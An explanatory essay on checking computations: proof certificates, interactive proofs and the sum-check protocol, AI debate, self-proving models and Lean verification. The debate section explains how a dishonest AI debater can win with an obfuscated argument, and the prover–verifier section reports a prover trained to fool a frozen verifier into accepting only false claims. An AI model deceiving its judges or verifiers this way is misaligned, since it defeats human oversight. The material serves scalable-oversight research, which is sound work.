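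The checking program has 6,646 lines of code, few enough for a person to read. It stores numbers in a format that makes addition and subtraction exact, so it avoids the rounding problem that affects many neural network verifiers. If the solver that produced the certificate made a small error, the checker gets a slightly weaker bound instead of a false one.

A system can be good at finding the best option and still be unable to prove that the option is the best. In December 2024 Keld Helsgaun, a specialist in fast approximate methods, received the distances between 81,998 bars in South Korea. He found the shortest tour the next day, but according to the University of Waterloo's *Slice of Jeju*, proving that it was the shortest took about two more months. The whole computation used roughly 44 processor-years.

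A lower bound on the length of the shortest route is useful even if it is slightly below the length of the best route found. The University of Waterloo's *Solving TSPs* tracks progress on a tour of about 1.9 million places around the world. In October 2025 Yuichi Nagata shortened the record by 44 metres. Nobody knows whether his tour is the shortest, but the best lower bound proves that it is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible tour.

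### Proving that no solution exists

The earlier example of a formula that no assignment satisfies had four clauses:

(x or y) and (not x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x or not y)

Whatever x is, the first two clauses force y to be true and the last two force it to be false. This contradiction proves that the formula has no solution, without a table of all four assignments. The clauses that a SAT solver learns from dead ends can form a longer proof of the same type. Each line is a new clause that passes a quick test against the earlier ones, and the last line is a contradiction. Checking such a proof takes time polynomial in its length, but the proof itself may be enormous.

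The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that this is impossible. The numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured this way, and a computer can check such a colouring in a second. But the numbers up to 7,825 have more than 10^2355 possible colourings, all of which fail.

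Their formula has one variable for each number and two clauses for each triple. One clause rules out coloring all three numbers red, and the other rules out coloring them all blue. The program split the problem into a million cases and solved them on 800 processor cores in about two days, or 35,000 processor-hours. The resulting proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Compression reduced it only to 14 terabytes, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file that records how the program split the cases. Anyone can use the file to rebuild the proof in about 13,000 processor-hours and check it in another 16,000. Together, these steps take most of the processor time needed to solve the problem again, so this certificate saves the checker far less work than the one for the 85,900-city tour.

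The checker could also have a bug. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check by a formally verified program. The researchers converted the proof into a more detailed 389-terabyte version, which took 2,608 processor-days to check. They note that this confirms the theorem only if the formula correctly expresses the question about triples. Heule and colleagues generated the formula with a 19-line program, which a person can check by reading.

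The limit of 7,825 has a short explanation. In every valid colouring of the smaller numbers, 5,180 and 5,865 have the same colour, and 625 and 7,800 both have the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't have either colour. But this explanation relies on another claim about every valid colouring, which Heule and colleagues needed a computer to establish. They don't know whether there is a proof that a person could follow.

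### Asking random questions

*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares an ordinary certificate to a proof in a book, which readers must check without questioning the author. In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited time puts randomly chosen questions to a prover with unlimited computing power. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, and any prover has only a small probability of convincing it of a false one.

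Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, give a simple example. A prover claims that two networks of points and lines differ by more than the labels on their points. The verifier secretly picks one network, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row.

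In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that IP = PSPACE (*State of the Art Report*, 2023). IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier. PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, contains every coNP problem, including whether a ReLU network ever gives a forbidden output. It also contains the road-closure problems in which the company, the storm and the dispatcher take turns. A verifier can therefore check all of these claims quickly if it accepts a tiny chance of error and has a prover that can answer its questions.

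### Checking a count with the sum-check protocol

Many interactive proofs rely on the sum-check protocol, which lets a verifier check a sum with exponentially many terms. The first step is to turn logic into arithmetic. If 1 means true and 0 means false, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. This formula gives the right answer when x and y are 0 or 1, but the verifier can also put in other numbers.

Take the bank that lends to anyone with a steady job and at least one of savings, a guarantor and a home. If j, s, g and h stand for the four answers, the decision is

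f = j × (1 − (1 − s)(1 − g)(1 − h))

which is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. The bank claims that 7 of the 16 possible forms lead to a loan, so f adds up to 7 over all of them.

In the first round, the bank replaces j with an unknown X, adds up f over the eight combinations of the other answers, and gets 7X. The auditor checks that the values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to 7, as the bank claimed. The auditor then picks a random number, say 5, and puts it in for X, which gives 35. The bank now has to prove that f adds up to 35 over the eight combinations when j = 5. Each further round removes another variable in the same way.

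| Round | Bank's formula | Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | Auditor's random number | Next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7X | 0 + 7 = 7 | j = 5 | 35 |
| 2 | 15 + 5X | 15 + 20 = 35 | s = 3 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 − 10X | 20 + 10 = 30 | g = 4 | −20 |
| 4 | −25 + 30X | −25 + 5 = −20 | h = 2 | 35 |

Finally, the auditor calculates f for j = 5, s = 3, g = 4 and h = 2. The result is 5 × (1 − (−2)(−3)(−1)) = 35, which matches the last claim, so the auditor accepts.

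Suppose the bank had claimed eight loans instead. The correct formula, 7X, would fail the first check, so the bank would have to send a different one, such as 8X. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point. Unless the auditor happens to pick that point, the bank is left with another false claim (at X = 5, 40 instead of 35) and has to lie again in the next round. In the last step, the auditor calculates f directly and discovers the lie.

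In practice, the auditor picks from a huge range of numbers and does all the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime. With a form of 60 fields, a prime of about 2 × 10^18 and straight-line formulas like these, a false claim has less than one chance in 10^16 of passing. Formulas with higher powers of X raise that chance slightly. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) checks the mathematics behind the protocol in Isabelle, a program for verifying proofs.

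To prove that no form gets an illegal rate, the bank would claim that the number of such forms is 0. The auditor would do work proportional to the number of fields, plus one calculation of f. But the bank would have to add up f over every possible form, unless the structure of f allows a shortcut. The protocol moves the exponential work to the bank without reducing it. The auditor also needs the model's formula, since a model that only accepts completed forms can't process a form with j = 5.

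Czerner and colleagues built an interactive proof into a model checker, a program that verifies properties of systems with finitely many states, such as electronic circuits. The model checker first solves a problem, then answers a verifier's queries about its record of the calculation. In their tests, the model checker had up to 15 minutes per problem, and the verifier never needed more than 3.6 seconds. The chance of accepting a wrong result was at most about one in four million. However, their model checker took about six times as long on average to solve a problem as a standard one. The record is usually much shorter than the calculation, but it can become exponentially long in the worst case.

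A verifier can question two provers who can't communicate and compare their answers, as detectives do with separated suspects. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes how this lets a polynomial-time verifier check calculations that take exponentially many steps.

### Debate between two AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a large change to a computer program. One system writes the code and the other claims that one function gives a wrong result. The first traces the function step by step, the second disputes one step, and after a few more exchanges they disagree only about which version of a software library the company uses. The judge can look that up without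 reading the code.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with limited time can settle very hard questions by judging a debate, but they assumed that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Without that assumption, a dishonest debater can win with an obfuscated argument, one that contains an error neither side can find. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both sides that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. The honest debater has to pick a range to dispute, then one of ten smaller ranges within it, and so on for hundreds of rounds, with practically no chance of ending at a factor. In 2020, Beth Barnes described similar arguments that had appeared in earlier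 debate experiments.

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published in 2024, avoids this problem by requiring the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater can then win with a realistic amount of computing. In the code example, however, the first system would have to document how and why every piece of the program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection.

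In prover–estimator debate, the second system only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and no longer has to find the error.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the true answer is "yes".
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator then gives probabilities for the subclaims. If the prover said "too high" or "too low", it gains points when these new probabilities point to an error in that direction and loses points when they point the other way.
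4. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
5. When the claim is simple enough, the prover says once more whether the estimate is too high or too low. A human then judges the claim, and the prover gains or loses points depending on whether it was right about the error.

If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't point to a serious mistake in those estimates, so it gains almost nothing from the obfuscated argument.

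An honest prover must know the answer to every subclaim it uses, and its argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To reverse the majority, a quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together. But if an argument has 100 steps that must all be right, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could be wrong every time. The protocol rejects arguments like this even when they are correct.

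Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that beats it on average with a moderate amount of extra computing. That amount grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step. With ten subclaims, the formula includes a factor of about a billion, so the prover can use only a few at a time. The proof doesn't give a practical way to build the estimator, because the construction needs the true answers. They hope training will find one. The theorem holds on average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee a correct verdict on any particular one.

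The paper contains theorems and suggestions for experiments. Most tests of other forms of debate have used language models as both debaters and judges, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that judgements on standard datasets were more accurate in some of these tests. Human judges may do worse than the theory assumes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that performs every check exactly, but human reviewers make mistakes.

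### Models that prove their own answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the kind used in language models to give an answer and then prove to a fixed verification program that it is right. The network can still make mistakes, but on every input the verifier rejects a wrong answer with high probability, so a mistake will most likely leave the user with no answer instead of a wrong one. A model's accuracy on a test set gives no such assurance about a single answer.

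They tested this on the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A checker can confirm that the answer for 84 and 30 is 6 by verifying that 6 divides both and that 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, so no common divisor is larger than 6. Given the multipliers 3 and −1, the checker therefore doesn't need to search through the larger candidates.

A lecture at MIT describes two ways to train such models. In transcript learning, the model learns from examples of exchanges with the verifier. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model makes its own attempts and learns from whether the verifier accepts them. The experiment shows that a network can learn to produce proofs, but not that this saves work on hard problems, because Euclid's algorithm already finds greatest common divisors quickly.

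Someone also has to write the verifier. An earlier approach instead trained it together with the prover, and *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) shows how this can go wrong. The researchers trained two networks to cooperate, then froze the verifier and trained the prover to fool it. Every claim the verifier then accepted was false. A verifier that had trained against a prover trying to mislead it accepted only true claims. This result is encouraging, but the task was small and artificial, and a learned verifier offers no guarantee against methods of deception that nobody has tried.

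Hasan recommends that safety-critical systems attach a proof to every output, such as a proof that a vehicle's planned movement keeps the required stopping distance. This recommendation is sensible when the rule is precise. But a program that checks attached proofs is itself a fixed verifier, so the proposal doesn't fit well with Hasan's claim about what fixed verifiers can't do.

### Mathematics by AI, with and without Lean

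The mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in autumn 2026 show that a machine can check a proof in the same way whether a person or an AI system found it, and however long the search took. To use Lean, someone writes the theorem, its definitions and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program then checks each step.

In OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, the Lean proof covers only the weaker of the two time bounds. For that bound, reviewers can concentrate on whether the formal statement means what OpenAI says it means. To accept the stronger bound, they have to check every step of the written argument themselves. A mistake in the argument for the stronger bound wouldn't affect the refutation.

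Experts do miss errors in written proofs. The first preprint on prover–estimator debate had a mistake in its main theorem because of how it defined stability, and three of the co-authors later found and corrected the mistake. Lean would have rejected an invalid step, but it can't check whether a definition is the right one.

Suppose a formal version of the exponential time hypothesis accidentally allowed a different algorithm for each formula. The hypothesis would then be easy to refute, since every formula has a trivial algorithm that prints the right answer. Lean would accept the refutation even though it had nothing to do with the real hypothesis. Reviewers therefore have to read the statement and every definition it depends on, and check that the proof adds no assumptions. This is usually much less work than checking the whole proof, just as the 19-line program is easier to check than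 the 200-terabyte proof.

When Anthropic's proof that VP and VNP are different appeared, only Lean had checked it. Lean's check is better evidence that the individual steps are correct than an expert's quick reading would be, but an expert is still needed to judge whether the formal definitions of VP and VNP are the usual ones.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could provide Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims, where a single wrong step can invalidate the argument, and use prover–estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Lean can't check a claim that nobody has stated formally, such as that an answer contains no dangerous advice.

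### When there may be no short proof

If NP and coNP are different, then in every proof system with quickly checkable proofs, some formulas without a solution have no short proof that they have none. Whether a particular formula has a short proof can depend on the system. The format that Heule and colleagues used lets a proof introduce new variables as abbreviations, which give even the pigeonhole formulas from earlier short proofs. But a solver has to find useful abbreviations among endless possibilities.

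Heule and colleagues conjecture that for any number of colours, if you colour the whole numbers from 1 up to a large enough limit, three numbers with a² + b² = c² will have the same colour. For each number of colours, checking every colouring up to the right limit would prove this. But they also raise the more extreme possibility that the proofs grow so quickly as colours are added that the general statement has no proof in the standard foundations of mathematics, even if it is true.

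Interactive proofs avoid a long document, but an honest prover must still be able to answer the checker's questions. If an AI system found a good route with a rule of thumb and has no lower bound on the route's length, no protocol can enable it to prove that the route is the shortest. A company that insisted on such a proof for the South Korean tour would have waited two months to use a route that Helsgaun found in a day. It might do better to accept any route that comes with a proof that it is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest one.
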